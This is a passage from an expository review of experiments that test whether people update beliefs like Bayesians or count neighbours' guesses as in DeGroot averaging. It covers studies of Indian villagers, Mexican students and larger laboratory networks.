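For people who also saw guesses, β was 1.27, γ was 0.65 and ψ was 0.63. Copying helps them. Suppose, for example, that 44 of 80 balls are red, which makes the odds about 26 to 1 in favour of the red urn. Someone who responded only to the balls would guess red 66 percent of the time. This rises to 79 percent if the person she looks at guessed red and falls to 50 percent if that person guessed green. When everyone looks at others who are right 66 percent of the time, accuracy rises to 69 percent. If the tally stayed the same, accuracy would settle at 70 percent.

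Copying adds nothing more after that, because the people being copied have begun to copy too. If people put too much weight on others' guesses, the balls would hardly matter and the group could keep repeating its early mistakes. A moderate weight avoids this, since a large lead in the count can outweigh any guess.

Responding to others' guesses seemed to help people of different abilities. Agranov and colleagues divided participants by their scores on a six-question intelligence test. Among the lower scorers, those who responded more to others' guesses in close cases were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those who responded less. Among the higher scorers, the figures were 91 and 81 percent. Copying may not have caused these differences, because people who watched the guesses closely may also have watched the balls more closely.

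### When copying does not help

In the main comparison, every ball stayed on the screen, so copying others could not hide any evidence. On Dasaratha and He's networks, a person who copied others did not reveal her private signal to anyone who chose after her.

Agranov and colleagues also ran versions in which people saw others' guesses but only their own balls. These people were right about 8 percentage points more often than people who played alone, and about 8 points less often than those who saw all the balls. They did no better in groups of eight than in groups of four. When people saw all the balls as well as the guesses, groups of eight were right 6.5 points more often than groups of four.

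This does not necessarily mean that people in the larger groups counted the same evidence twice. Even perfect Bayesians who see only one another's guesses gain little from extra members in the long run, because their guesses soon reflect overlapping information.

Having only one other person to copy may not be enough to make people's guesses more accurate. In an experiment by Kirill Evdokimov and Umberto Garfagnini with groups of two, which Agranov and colleagues summarise, seeing the other person's guesses made no significant difference to accuracy.

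Copying also fails to correct mistakes that most people share. Enke and Zimmermann gave their overlapping reports to groups of four buyers and four sellers, who traded an asset worth the number being estimated. The traders saw one another's offers and learned the true value after each round. The traders' typical neglect score was still 0.69, and the market price was often too high when computer A's estimate was high and too low when that estimate was low.

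## A direct test on networks: villagers in India and students in Mexico

On a network, people guess repeatedly, and Bayes' rule and the majority form of DeGroot lead to the same guess in the first two rounds. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two rules only from the third round onwards, and only if people still have something to infer by then.

### Three-person networks

Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv were the first to run experiments of this kind. *Confronting Theory with Experimental Data and vice versa* (Kariv 2009) describes the design. Three participants tried to guess which of two equally likely states was true. Each session had 15 games of six rounds. Private signals were right 2/3 of the time. In some sessions everyone received a signal, while in others each person had only a 2/3 or 1/3 chance of receiving one.

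The experimenters used three networks. In the complete network, everyone saw everyone else's guesses. In the star, Ann saw Bob's and Carol's guesses, but they saw only hers. In the circle, Ann saw only Bob's guesses, Bob saw only Carol's, and Carol saw only Ann's.

Choi, Gale and Kariv (2012) found in *Social learning in networks* that Bayesian theory could account for what people did in a variety of these settings. They used quantal response, so people in their model make mistakes and allow for other people's. An earlier working paper on three-person networks, *A Theory and Experiments of Learning in Social Networks*, found that this version fitted better than one without mistakes.

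Choi, Gallo and Kariv (2015) write in *Networks in the laboratory* that the Bayesian model fit imperfectly in some settings and that individuals differed a good deal. Choi later sorted participants by the number of rounds in which they kept drawing new inferences. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) report in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* that the most common type was close to a Bayesian.

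None of this rules out counting, because the two rules hardly ever disagree on such small networks. In a 2015 working paper, Chandrasekhar and colleagues found that the rules never disagreed on two of the three networks when all guesses had equal weight. In the complete network, everyone knows all three balls after the first round and has nothing more to learn. In the circle, each person knows her own ball and one other. If the two agree, she has no reason to change her guess, and if they differ, the evidence is balanced and she repeats her last guess. Nobody in the circle ever changes her guess under either rule, so later guesses add no information.

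The star is the exception. From the third round on, a Bayesian Bob copies Ann's last guess, because she has seen all three balls. Under the majority form, he counts his own guess and hers, and repeats his own if they differ, since that is a tie. The two rules disagree on 11 percent of decisions, all of them ties under the majority form. If Bob settled ties in Ann's favour, he would copy her under that form too.

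### Seven-person networks in Karnataka and Mexico City

Chandrasekhar and colleagues therefore moved to groups of seven. In 2011 they ran 95 sessions with 665 people from 19 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. In 2017 they ran 50 sessions with 350 undergraduates at ITAM, a highly ranked university in Mexico City.

Participants saw two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, and the other with five blue and two yellow. The experimenters picked one bag at random, and each person drew a ball from it, so each signal had a 5/7 chance of being right. Everyone then went to a separate station and received a map of the whole network with their own position on it. After each round, staff brought a sheet with the neighbours' guesses coloured in, and participants kept all the earlier sheets, so nobody had to rely on memory. Each game ended at random, after six rounds on average.

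Each group played three games, each on a different network. Participants won a prize if their guess was right in one randomly chosen round of one game. In India the prize was 100 rupees, which with a 20-rupee participation fee came to just under a day's wage. Students in Mexico could win 100 pesos on top of a 50-peso participation fee.

The researchers searched the possible seven-person networks for ones on which the two rules disagreed often enough to tell them apart. To reduce the number of ties, they left out any network in which someone had fewer than two links. Even on the networks they chose, the rules disagree on only 7 to 10 percent of decisions. That is no more than on the three-person star, but these disagreements depend much less on how people settle ties.

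### How the two rules come apart

One of the three networks consists of three triangles joined at their corners:

- Ann, Bob and Carol are linked to one another.
- Bob, Dan and Eve are linked to one another.
- Carol, Frank and Grace are linked to one another.

Bob and Carol have four neighbours each, and the others have two. So everyone counts an odd number of guesses, including their own, and ties cannot occur.

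If Bob, Dan and Eve draw blue balls and the other four draw yellow, nobody ever changes their guess under the majority form. Bob counts three blues and two yellows, and Dan and Eve see only blue. The three are a clan that agrees, so they always guess blue.

If all seven are Bayesians and know it, they end up agreeing on yellow:

| Round | Carol, Frank and Grace | Ann | Bob | Dan and Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
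| 1 | yellow | yellow | blue | blue |
| 2 | yellow | yellow | blue | blue |
| 3 | yellow | blue | blue | blue |
| 4 | yellow | yellow | yellow | blue |
| 5 | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow |

After the first round, Bob knows of three blue balls and two yellow. When Carol says yellow again in the second round, he can infer that Frank and Grace do not both hold blue balls, because she would have switched if they did. The probability he assigns to the yellow bag rises from 29 to 43 percent, which is not enough to change his guess. Ann can work out the same facts from Bob's and Carol's second guesses, and she switches to blue.

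Carol infers from Bob's second guess that Dan and Eve both hold blue balls, so she now knows the colors of all seven balls. If Frank or Grace had drawn a blue ball, Carol would say blue in the third round. She says yellow, so Ann and Bob can conclude that four of the seven balls are yellow, and both switch to yellow. Dan and Eve follow Bob one round later.

### Four tests

Chandrasekhar and colleagues looked for four patterns that separate the rules, and each can be seen on this network:

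- Bob, Dan and Eve stay on blue if they follow the majority form. Bayesians in their position change.
- Dan and Eve should copy Bob's last guess from the third round on, because Bob sees everyone they see and two more people. Under the majority form, they can outvote him.
- A Bayesian who has learned which colour most of the seven balls are never changes her guess again. If Carol sees four yellow balls in the first round, for example, she knows that yellow has the majority. Under the majority form, she would still switch if enough of her neighbours later said blue.
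- After the first round, Bob should ignore Dan and Eve. Their first guesses revealed their balls, and they hear from nobody whom he does not hear himself. Under the majority form, he keeps counting them.

The table gives the results for cases that test each pattern. A group of Bayesians who knew they were all Bayesians would score 0 percent throughout, and a group that followed the majority form would score 100 percent.

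| Behaviour | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Clan stayed on a wrong guess that Bayesians would have changed | 70 of 74 (94.6%) | 10 of 33 (30.3%) |
| Person failed to copy a better-informed neighbour | 116 of 140 (82.9%) | 61 of 112 (54.5%) |
| Person knew enough to infer the majority of the balls, but changed her guess to match her neighbours | 69 of 73 (94.5%) | 21 of 35 (60.0%) |
| Person responded to a neighbour who had nothing to add | 148 of 159 (93.1%) | 35 of 57 (61.4%) |

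The villagers behaved almost exactly as the majority form predicts, while the students were divided. In all four rows, the gap between the samples is far larger than chance would produce.

The first two rows are weaker evidence of counting than they look, partly because a stubborn person who repeats her last guess would also stay on a wrong guess and fail to copy a neighbour. Stubbornness cannot explain the third row, where people changed a guess they should have kept, as they would if they were counting.

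The other reason is that both predictions assume everyone is Bayesian and knows that everyone else is. Suppose Bob is Bayesian but knows that the other six follow the majority form. Carol will then say yellow in every round, whether Frank and Grace hold two yellow balls or only one, so Bob learns nothing from her third guess. His probability for yellow stays at 43 percent, and he is right to keep saying blue, even though an observer would see him as part of a stuck clan. The predictions in the last two rows hold for any mixture of people in the group.

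The copying rule also needs a tighter condition than the one Chandrasekhar and colleagues give. They require only that a person have a better-informed neighbour, but Ann has two, Bob and Carol, and she cannot copy both when they disagree, as they do in the second round of the example. Agranov and colleagues show that copying is safe if one neighbour sees everyone that the person and each of her other neighbours see. Dan and Eve meet this condition, but Ann does not. The difference probably matters little for the results in India, because the 2015 working paper tested only people in positions like Dan's. It tested them in cases where the two rules required different guesses, and they failed to copy in 83 percent of the 98 cases.

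Even the last two predictions assume that everyone's first guess matches the colour of their ball. If 13 percent of first guesses went against the ball, a neighbour's guess would have a likelihood ratio of 1.9 instead of 2.5. Carol could then not be certain which colour had the majority, and a neighbour's later guesses might help her spot a mistake. Some responses counted as errors in the table may therefore have been sensible, though this could hardly explain error rates above 90 percent.

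A more obvious test would be to see whether people respond again to a ball they already know about when it comes back to them through a neighbour's second guess, but a positive result would not prove double counting. In the 2015 working paper, Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran this test with a regression, which estimates how much each group of balls affected the third guess. The coefficient for balls that could come back in this way was 0.17. Simulated followers of the majority form also produced 0.17, but simulated perfect Bayesians on the same networks still produced 0.10. Researchers who use this test on real networks could therefore easily mistake Bayesians for counters.

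### Whose guesses the villagers counted

The 2015 working paper compared three versions of the majority form and found that equal weights fitted the villagers' guesses best. The other two versions gave more weight to well-connected neighbours, one by counting their links and the other by also taking into account how well connected their own neighbours were. Given what each person had seen so far, the equal-weights version matched 94 percent of the villagers' guesses, compared with about 90 percent for the other two and 74 percent for a model in which everyone is Bayesian.

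The gap is much smaller when each model has to predict a whole game from the seven balls alone. The majority form with equal weights then matched 88 percent of the guesses, and the Bayesian model matched 82 percent. The models agree on most of those guesses, so a high overall score is weak evidence for either.

### Estimating the share of Bayesians

The four tests use only a small part of the data, so Chandrasekhar and colleagues also estimated which mix of two types of people would best explain the guesses. In their model, each person is a Bayesian with probability π and otherwise follows the majority form. Bayesians know π but not which people are Bayesians, so they have to infer their neighbours' types as well as the colour of the bag.

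The estimate takes four steps:

1. Measure how often people make mistakes. Both types should go with the majority in the second round, so any other guess in that round is a mistake. The rate was 12.9 percent in India and 13.4 percent in Mexico.
2. Choose a value of π and list the possible ways of assigning the two types to seven people, of which there are 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128. For each one, calculate what every person should guess in every round, given the balls they drew.
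3. Compare these predictions with the actual guesses from the third round on. A guess that matches has a probability of about 0.87, and one that does not match has a probability of about 0.13. Average these probabilities over the 128 assignments, giving more weight to those that are more likely under the chosen π.
4. Combine the results for all the guesses, repeat with other values of π, and keep the value that makes the actual guesses most probable.

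An estimated 10 percent of the villagers in India were Bayesians (π = 0.1, standard error 0.130), as were an estimated 50 percent of the students in Mexico (π = 0.5, standard error 0.184).

A rough calculation shows where these numbers come from. When the two rules require different guesses, a follower of the majority form makes the majority guess 87 percent of the time and a Bayesian makes it by mistake 13 percent of the time:

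share of majority guesses = 0.87 × (1 − π) + 0.13 × π

Among the students, this share was between 54.5 and 61.4 percent in the three tests of individual guesses, which gives a π between 0.34 and 0.44. Among the villagers, the failures to copy give a π of about 0.06. Their other two shares are above 87 percent, higher than the formula allows even if nobody is Bayesian. The villagers must therefore have made fewer mistakes in these cases than in the second round, perhaps because many of the second-round mistakes came from people reluctant to guess against their own ball.

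Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of Bayesians runs from 0 to about 35 percent in India and from about 14 to 86 percent in Mexico. The difference between the two estimates, 40 percentage points, is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The four tests are better evidence that the samples differed.

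Chandrasekhar and colleagues made a second estimate, which predicts each guess from what the person had seen instead of from the balls alone. It gave 0.1 for India and 0.4 for Mexico, with standard errors of 0.113 and 0.268. This estimate uses guesses only up to the third round. By the fourth, in 58 percent of sessions, at least one person had seen a combination of guesses that was impossible under the model.

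### Why the model leaves out what people know about mistakes

Those impossible combinations arise because the model's Bayesians assume that other people never make mistakes. Suppose Dan has a blue ball and sees Bob and Eve say blue in the first round, but Eve says yellow in the second. No set of balls can explain her switch, because she knows about the same three blue balls. A sensible person would decide that Eve had made a mistake, but Bayes' rule gives the model's Bayesian no answer, because he gave this event a probability of zero.

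The natural remedy is the quantal response model that Choi, Gale and Kariv used, but the calculation is infeasible with seven people. Without mistakes, the balls and the types determine every guess. But when anyone can make a mistake in any round, a Bayesian has to consider every possible history of guesses, including guesses she cannot see, and the number of histories multiplies with each round.

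Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculated how long this would take for a six-round game. If a computer needed one second for the model in which everyone is Bayesian and nobody errs, it would need four and a half hours for the mixture of two types. A model in which people make mistakes and allow for them would take about 377 million years, even without a mixture of types. That estimate is specific to their method of calculation, but the hardness results for Bayesian reasoning make a much faster general method unlikely.

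So the model that did well on three-person networks was never tested against the majority form on seven-person ones. The Bayesian model that did worse in India assumed that people take every guess at face value, which is a poor assumption when one guess in eight is a mistake. In sequence experiments, allowing for mistakes explained a good deal of behaviour that had looked like counting.

In the 2015 working paper, the precision of the estimated Bayesian share in India depended heavily on how the researchers treated the impossible combinations. When they counted them as failures of the Bayesian model, the best estimate was zero, with a standard error of 0.014. When they left them out, the estimate was still zero, but the standard error rose to 0.32, and the data were consistent with almost any share.

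### Few cases and only two types

Some of the figures rest on very few cases. The Mexican result for clans comes from 33 cases, and its standard error of 14 percentage points means the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 59 percent. The test of whether students kept their guess once they could infer the majority uses only 35 cases. *Econometrica*, which published the experiment, has since published *A Comment on “Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks”*.

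The model has only two types, so anyone who follows another rule has to count as the better-fitting type making mistakes. A student who copied Bob when he seemed confident and otherwise stuck with her own guess would sometimes look like a Bayesian and sometimes like a counter. An estimate of 50 percent could mean that half the students were Bayesians, or that most of them reasoned correctly about half the time. On networks of 18 people, Agranov and colleagues found that no mixture of these two types matched what participants did.

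Participants could say only "yellow" or "blue", so the experiment tested counting rather than averaging. Counting may be more relevant to the villages, since a farmer can often see which crop a neighbour has planted but not how sure the neighbour was. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the majority form on maps of real social networks in 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60 percent of the time. On average, between 20 and 25 percent of households got stuck on the wrong answer, and in the worst village more than 45 percent did.

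### What the two samples have in common and what they do not

The instructions, bags and networks were the same in both countries, and the second-round error rates were almost equal. The villagers are therefore unlikely to have understood the task less well than the students or cared less about the prize.

Schooling is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The villagers came from randomly chosen households, while the students had answered an email sent to economics and political science students, and some of them had probably studied probability or game theory. The experiments took place six years apart. In India, each participant had a staff member at their station, whereas in Mexico two people supervised all seven participants.

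The students may also have trusted one another more, which could explain part of the gap. Copying Bob makes sense only if he uses what he sees, and a student at a selective university has more reason to expect this of her classmates than a villager has to expect it of six anonymous neighbours. An experimenter could separate the effect of trust from that of reasoning ability by telling some participants that computers programmed to use Bayes' rule would fill the other six places.

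## Other network experiments: partial support for averaging and rival rules

Some experimenters tested averaging rather than counting by letting people exchange numbers. Others kept the yes-or-no guesses from the experiments in India and Mexico but used networks of up to 40 people.

### Exchanging numbers in groups of four

Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, gave each member of a group of four a noisy number of her own. The group then exchanged estimates for twelve rounds. In one of their two networks, listening was not mutual:

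- Ann heard Dan.
- Bob heard Ann.
- Carol heard Ann and Bob.
- Dan heard Ann and Carol.

Since the four starting numbers were equally reliable, a group that used them well would give each a weight of 25 percent in its final estimate. Under DeGroot averaging with equal weights, Ann's number gets 42 percent because all three others hear her. Only Ann hears Dan, but his number gets 32 percent because she passes it on to everyone.

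Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested the same network again with 76 students in Valencia. A computer drew a target number and showed it to each participant with a random error added. Groups exchanged estimates for sixteen rounds for each of four targets. A perfect estimate earned €4, and the payment fell with the square of the estimate's error.

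The table compares the weights that the two teams estimated with the predictions of three rules:

| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number counts equally | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| DeGroot averaging | 42% | 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Extra weight for people who hear more | 29% | 13% | 26% | 32% |
| Participants of Corazzini and colleagues | 27% | 20% | 22% | 31% |
| Participants of Brandts and colleagues | 46% | 3% | 21% | 29% |

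In the first experiment, the weights were more unequal than chance would explain, a mild sign of double counting. Added up over the four people, they differ from equal weights by 16 percentage points and from the averaging prediction by 32. A group with these weights would make estimates with a variance only 3 percent above that of the plain mean. The variance would be 25 percent above that of the plain mean under DeGroot averaging, and more than a third above it with the weights from Valencia.

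Carol and Dan, who each heard two people, had more influence relative to Ann than averaging predicts. Corazzini and colleagues therefore proposed that people pay more attention to neighbours who have more sources. Battiston and Stanca (2015), in *Boundedly Rational Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, write the rule as:

weight that *i* gives to *j* = *d*<sub>j</sub><sup>ρ</sup> / (sum of *d*<sub>h</sub><sup>ρ</sup> over everyone *i* hears, including herself)

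Here *d*<sub>j</sub> is the number of other people that *j* hears. If ρ is 0, the rule is averaging with equal weights. If ρ is 1, as in the third row of the table, someone who hears two people counts twice as much as someone who hears one.

The Valencia results fit ordinary averaging better. Brandts and colleagues could reject both equal influence and the rule that favours good listeners, but not DeGroot averaging. They got a similar result in Barcelona with a different lopsided network. Averaging predicts weights of 38, 7, 19 and 36 percent there, and the estimates were 36, 7, 22 and 34 percent.

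They suggest that their task encouraged a simple rule. Participants did not know how large the errors in their numbers were, and even perfect reasoning could earn them nothing if the errors were large. Participants may therefore have put little effort into studying the network.

Battiston and Stanca tested the listening effect more directly. In the original experiment, the people who heard more also differed in how many listeners they had, so either could have affected their influence. Battiston and Stanca designed a network to compare people who had the same number of listeners but heard different numbers of people. Those who heard more had more influence. People therefore take account of how well informed their neighbours are, but only to a limited extent.

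### The right weights without the right rule

The weights in Valencia and Barcelona were close to those of DeGroot averaging, but groups did not move towards agreement in the way it predicts. Brandts and colleagues also ran a network in which four people sat in a circle and exchanged numbers with their two neighbours. With equal weights, differences of opinion in this circle shrink to at most a third each round, so a gap of 50 would be less than 0.00001 after fifteen updates.

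None of the groups in Barcelona, on either network, ended with four identical estimates. By the last round, the standard deviation of estimates within the group had fallen below 10 in about three-quarters of cases, but below 0.1 in only 6 percent.

A group can also reach the DeGroot weights under other updating rules. Suppose each person moves only a quarter of the way from her last estimate towards the average of what she hears. The group takes longer to agree, but Ann's number still ends up with 42 percent of the weight in the first network, and the other three people's shares are also unchanged. We can therefore infer from the final weights whose information dominated the discussion, but not how much attention people paid to their own last estimate.

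### Passing on the source

Participants in these experiments could send only a number. In conversation, Bob could tell Carol, "My own figure was 30, and Ann told me 90." Carol has already heard Ann's 90, so she can count each figure once.

If people *tag* information by naming its source, they can avoid double counting without knowing the network. Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015), in *Treasure Hunt*, studied social learning in a field experiment in which people could talk freely. They concluded that tagging explained their data better than double counting, after accounting for the large amount of information that is never passed on. Brandts and colleagues, however, cite the study as containing some field evidence consistent with the DeGroot model.

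Laboratory results on double counting may therefore overstate the problem when people can explain where their opinions come from. They apply more directly when people see only a rating, a price or a choice.

### Networks of forty people

Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in Networks*, returned to yes-or-no guesses but with 40 people at a time. One bag held seven green balls and three red, the other the reverse, so each person's ball was right 70 percent of the time. A game lasted twelve rounds, and people saw the guesses of about four others on average. The experimenters used three main networks:

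- In the *Erdős–Rényi* network, links were random.
- In the *Stochastic Block* network, there were eight communities of five, with many links inside each community and few between them.
- In the *Royal Family* network, everyone saw the same three people, plus the next person around a ring.

Four groups played six games on each network. Choi, Goyal and colleagues used a generous definition of consensus. A group reached a correct consensus if, in the second half of the game, it had covered more than 30 percent of the distance from its starting balls to unanimity on the right colour. The same standard in the other direction defined a wrong consensus. They also simulated the majority form of DeGroot with the same balls:

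| Network | Outcome | Games with people | Simulated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | Correct consensus | 13 | 21 |
| | Wrong consensus | 1 | 1 |
| | No consensus | 10 | 2 |
| Communities | Correct consensus | 8 | 12 |
| | Wrong consensus | 0 | 0 |
| | No consensus | 16 | 12 |
| Royal Family | Correct consensus | 15 | 19 |
| | Wrong consensus | 5 | 5 |
| | No consensus | 4 | 0 |

The networks differed as the simulation predicted. Groups most often agreed on the wrong colour in the Royal Family network and most often stayed divided in the network of communities. That disagreement was mainly between communities, since 52 percent of communities were unanimous, compared with 38 percent of equivalent sets of five people in the random network.

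People agreed less often than the simulated players, though, and learned much less. In the random network, people achieved 30 percent of the possible improvement in correct guesses, against 88 percent in the simulation. Starting from 70 percent accuracy, people would end at about 79 percent and the simulated players at about 96 percent. When Choi, Goyal and colleagues let the simulated players go against the rule 10 to 15 percent of the time, the simulated level of agreement came close to the real one.

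### What these group outcomes can show

In a working paper version of *Learning in Canonical Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues describe the aggregate patterns as consistent with individuals following DeGroot's rule. But the patterns are also consistent with other rules.

The wrong consensus in the Royal Family network is an example. The chance that at least two of the three royals draw the wrong ball is 22 percent, or about five games in 24. Both the simulated and the real groups went wrong that often. Any rule under which people defer to the three royals would produce roughly this error rate, whether people average, copy one royal each, or follow the royals only when all three agree over several rounds.

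The simulations also ranked the networks in the same order when Choi, Goyal and colleagues changed the tie-breaking rule or added random mistakes. The ranking is therefore good evidence that the network matters, but weak evidence about how any one person responds to it.

Individual guesses are more informative. The majority form matched 88 percent of them, but this is less impressive when compared with simpler behaviour. Simulated people who repeated the colour of their own ball in every round matched the rule's prediction 75 percent of the time, and those who guessed at random matched it 60 percent.

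The best evidence in *Learning in Networks* comes from guesses where the rules disagree. People followed their own ball 25 to 29 percent of the time when it contradicted the majority form, and followed the majority otherwise. They followed a better-informed neighbour, whom a Bayesian should have copied, in only 4 to 14 percent of cases when that neighbour contradicted the majority form, depending on the network. People also moved towards the majority form with practice. Excluding ties, it matched about 80 percent of guesses in the first game and nearly 90 percent in the sixth.

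### Discounting neighbours who hear one another

DeGroot averaging uses only the opinions of a person's neighbours, so knowing what the rest of the network looks like should make no difference. Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, tested this with groups of seven, arranged as a star, a circle or a kite. Some participants knew only who their own neighbours were. Others also knew how many links people had, and a third set saw the whole network.

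The information changed the share of correct guesses, which counts against simple averaging. Yet averaging fitted more individual decisions than Bayes' rule did. Each rule correctly predicted only about 25 to 30 percent of the beliefs that groups settled on.

Part of the reason may be that the evidence in this experiment was unusually weak. Each private signal was right with probability 4/7, and in every game exactly four of the seven signals were right. Someone who saw all seven would find one answer ahead by a single signal, so her posterior would be 4/7, or 57 percent, the same as if she had seen only her own signal. When the evidence is this weak, small differences in how people treat it can easily change a group's answer.

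Grimm and Mengel adjusted the averaging rule to describe what people did. In their version, a person gives more weight to her own opinion the higher her *clustering coefficient*, which is the share of pairs of her neighbours who are linked to each other. She divides the remaining weight equally among her neighbours. If none of her neighbours are linked to each other, the rule is ordinary averaging with equal weights.

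In the seven-person network of three joined triangles, for example, Ann's two neighbours are linked, so her coefficient is 1. Bob's four neighbours form six pairs, two of which are linked, so his coefficient is 1/3. Under the adjusted rule, Ann favours her own opinion more strongly, relative to equal weighting, than Bob favours his.

The rule is based on a sensible idea but is crude. It discounts even first-round guesses, which do not overlap yet, and in later rounds it discounts all neighbours equally. According to Agranov and colleagues, it still outperformed both averaging and Bayes' rule on two further networks that Grimm and Mengel tested in the laboratory.

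Manuel Mueller-Frank and Claudia Neri proposed another compromise. In their *quasi-Bayesian* model, a person applies Bayes' rule to her neighbours' guesses but treats each guess as if it reflected only that neighbour's private signal. This resembles Eyster and Rabin's naive inference, repeated in every round.

When all signals are equally strong, a quasi-Bayesian follows the majority, so the majority form of DeGroot is a special case of the quasi-Bayesian model. The two rules differ when both urns contain mostly *a* balls, because a quasi-Bayesian then gives a guess of B more weight than a guess of A. None of the network experiments described here used such urns, so we cannot use them to distinguish the two rules.

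Mueller-Frank and Neri based the model on general assumptions about updating and tested those assumptions with groups of five and seven. Participants knew only their own neighbours, and their signals were right two-thirds of the time. In groups of five, everyone ended with the right answer in 70 percent of games when all members were linked to one another, but in only 46.5 percent when four were linked only to the fifth.

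### People who cling to their first guess

*Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, by Agranov and colleagues, reports the results least favourable to both Bayes' rule and averaging. Each of 41 groups of 18 people played ten games on one of seven networks, with private signals that were right 70 percent of the time. Participants could see the whole network and all of their neighbours' earlier guesses. A game normally ended when nobody had changed a guess for three rounds, so people did not run out of time to learn.

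Of the seven networks, one was complete, three had one central person whom everybody could see, and three contained one or two tightly linked sets of nine.

More than 92 percent of first guesses matched the person's signal. In the second round, when Bayes' rule and the majority form still agree, a person should join the majority of the first-round guesses she has seen, including her own. Whether people did so depended on where they had started:

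| Network | Followed the majority when already in it | Followed the majority when in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98% | 62% |
| Star (17 people linked only to a centre) | 97% | 48% |
| Small cliques joined by a centre | 95% | 54% |
| One clique of nine, whose centre also sees nine outsiders | 96% | 35% |
| One clique of nine, each seeing one outsider | 95% | 58% |
| Two cliques of nine, one link between them | 95% | 57% |
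| Two cliques of nine, three links between them | 94% | 54% |

Agranov and colleagues call this *under-reaction to new information*. It resembles the extra weight people give their own signals when they choose in sequence. People were more willing to switch when they saw more guesses and when fewer of those guesses agreed with theirs, so they did respond to the strength of the evidence. But by the end, even people who could see all 17 others were right less than 87 percent of the time, though counting the first-round guesses would nearly always have given them the answer.

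### People who copy too rarely

From the third round, many people on these networks should have copied a better-informed neighbour, such as the centre of the star. When a person's second guess agreed with that neighbour's, she kept it at least 94 percent of the time. When the two guesses differed, she switched in 21 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the network and her place in it. Agranov and colleagues call this failure to copy *under-imitation*.

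In the star, a participant who refused to copy because she knew that people cling to their first guesses would have had a poor reason. Suppose Ann is at the centre and guesses A twice. Bob sees only her and has drawn a *b*. Their two balls cancel out, so before Ann's second guess Bob has no reason to expect most of the 18 balls to be *a* rather than *b*.

If most are *a*, Ann will stay with A. If most are *b*, she will stay with A about half the time, because she is reluctant to change her guess. So if she guesses A again, an *a* majority is twice as likely as a *b* majority, leaving ties aside, and Bob should switch to A. If Ann had changed her guess, he would have an even better reason to follow her. Yet only 46 percent of people in Bob's position copied a centre who disagreed with them.

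Agranov and colleagues analysed the other networks with a central person in the same way, using the observed rate at which centres stuck to their guesses. They found that doubt was justified only in the network with one clique and nine outsiders, when the centre had not changed her guess and at most one other clique member had initially agreed with her.

People did seem to look for signs that the central person was paying attention. Those who saw only a better-informed neighbour were 11 percentage points more likely to copy a guess that contradicted their own if that neighbour had just changed her mind. Members of a clique were more likely to copy such a guess if most of the people they could see agreed with the neighbour. Neither standard model predicts the first effect. Under DeGroot averaging, only the neighbour's latest opinion matters, and a fully Bayesian neighbour would be right as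 often when she kept her guess as when she changed it.

### Taking away the central person's signal

If people at the centre stick to their own signals, they might do better with no signal. Agranov and colleagues tested this in the network where one person links a clique to nine outsiders. They ran six new sessions in which everyone except the person at the centre received the same signals as in the original games, and all the participants knew that the centre had received none.

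| Outcome | Centre has a signal | Centre has no signal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone ends up right | 12% | 19% |
| Most people end up wrong | 12% | 7% |
| Group does worse than its starting signals | 22% | 9% |

Centres whose first guess was in the minority corrected it in the second round 90 percent of the time, up from 59 percent. By the end of the game, centres with no signal did as well as centres with a correct one. The group had 17 signals instead of 18, but its centre had no signal of its own to favour over the others' guesses.

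Other people also became more willing to copy. Disagreeing with the centre had lowered the nine outsiders' copying rate by 53 percentage points, and this effect shrank by more than a quarter. Clique members who disagreed with both the centre and most of the people around them changed even more. Those who disagreed with the centre but agreed with most of the people around them still rarely copied.

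One weakness of the comparison is that all the new sessions took place online with students from Ohio State University, while the original sessions on this network took place in laboratories in California and Tel Aviv. But the gain appeared mainly where a central participant who stuck to their own view would have done harm, and a general difference between the participants would not easily explain that pattern.

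### Why the usual repairs did not work

Quantal response cannot reconcile the Bayesian model with these results, because mistakes in the first round were too rare. Suppose someone in the complete network is one of three people who made one guess, while the other fifteen made the opposite guess. Even if 8 percent of first guesses went against the ball, the odds that her guess is wrong are about 4,000 to 1. Quantal response predicts almost no errors when the evidence is this clear, but the regression that Agranov and colleagues report implies that roughly a quarter of people in her position would keep their guess.

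Grimm and Mengel modify averaging in the natural way, by giving more weight to one's own opinion, but their rule does not fit these data. In the star, none of the centre's neighbours are linked to each other, so the rule reduces to equal weights and she should join the majority. Fewer than half of the centres in the minority did. In the complete network, where all the neighbours are linked, people should stick to their guesses more than the centres do, but they did so slightly less.

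A more general version lets each person choose her own fixed weight. She then has a threshold and switches whenever enough of her neighbours disagree with her. Agranov and colleagues could check this for 398 people by comparing the largest opposing majority each person resisted with the smallest one she gave in to. Only 65 of them, or 16 percent, behaved as a fixed threshold requires. One careless guess in ten games is enough to fail this test, so thresholds may describe more than 16 percent of people.

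Weights that change from round to round do not help either if people set them in advance, because they would then treat a neighbour the same whether or not she had just changed her mind.

A mixture of Bayesians and counters, such as the one that Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated in India and Mexico, cannot explain why about 40 percent or more of those in the minority did not switch in the second round, because both types would have joined the majority.

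Agranov and colleagues sketch three replacements but fit none to the data. One is a Bayesian who dislikes changing her mind. If switching lowers her payoff by *c*, where a correct guess is worth 1, she switches only when the probability of the other state is above (1 + *c*)/2. If *c* is 0.2, she must be more than 60 percent sure.

A fixed cost of this kind cannot explain why people keep their guess when the odds against it are 4,000 to 1, since the cost would have to be almost as large as the prize. Agranov and colleagues therefore suggest that the cost varies with the strength of the evidence, and perhaps with whether well-connected neighbours can see the mistake. Their second proposal is that people count guesses but give extra votes to their own last guess and to a better-informed neighbour who has shown that she responds to evidence. The third is a mixture model with more types of people,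 which could fit almost any data with enough types.

### When staying put looks like following a rule

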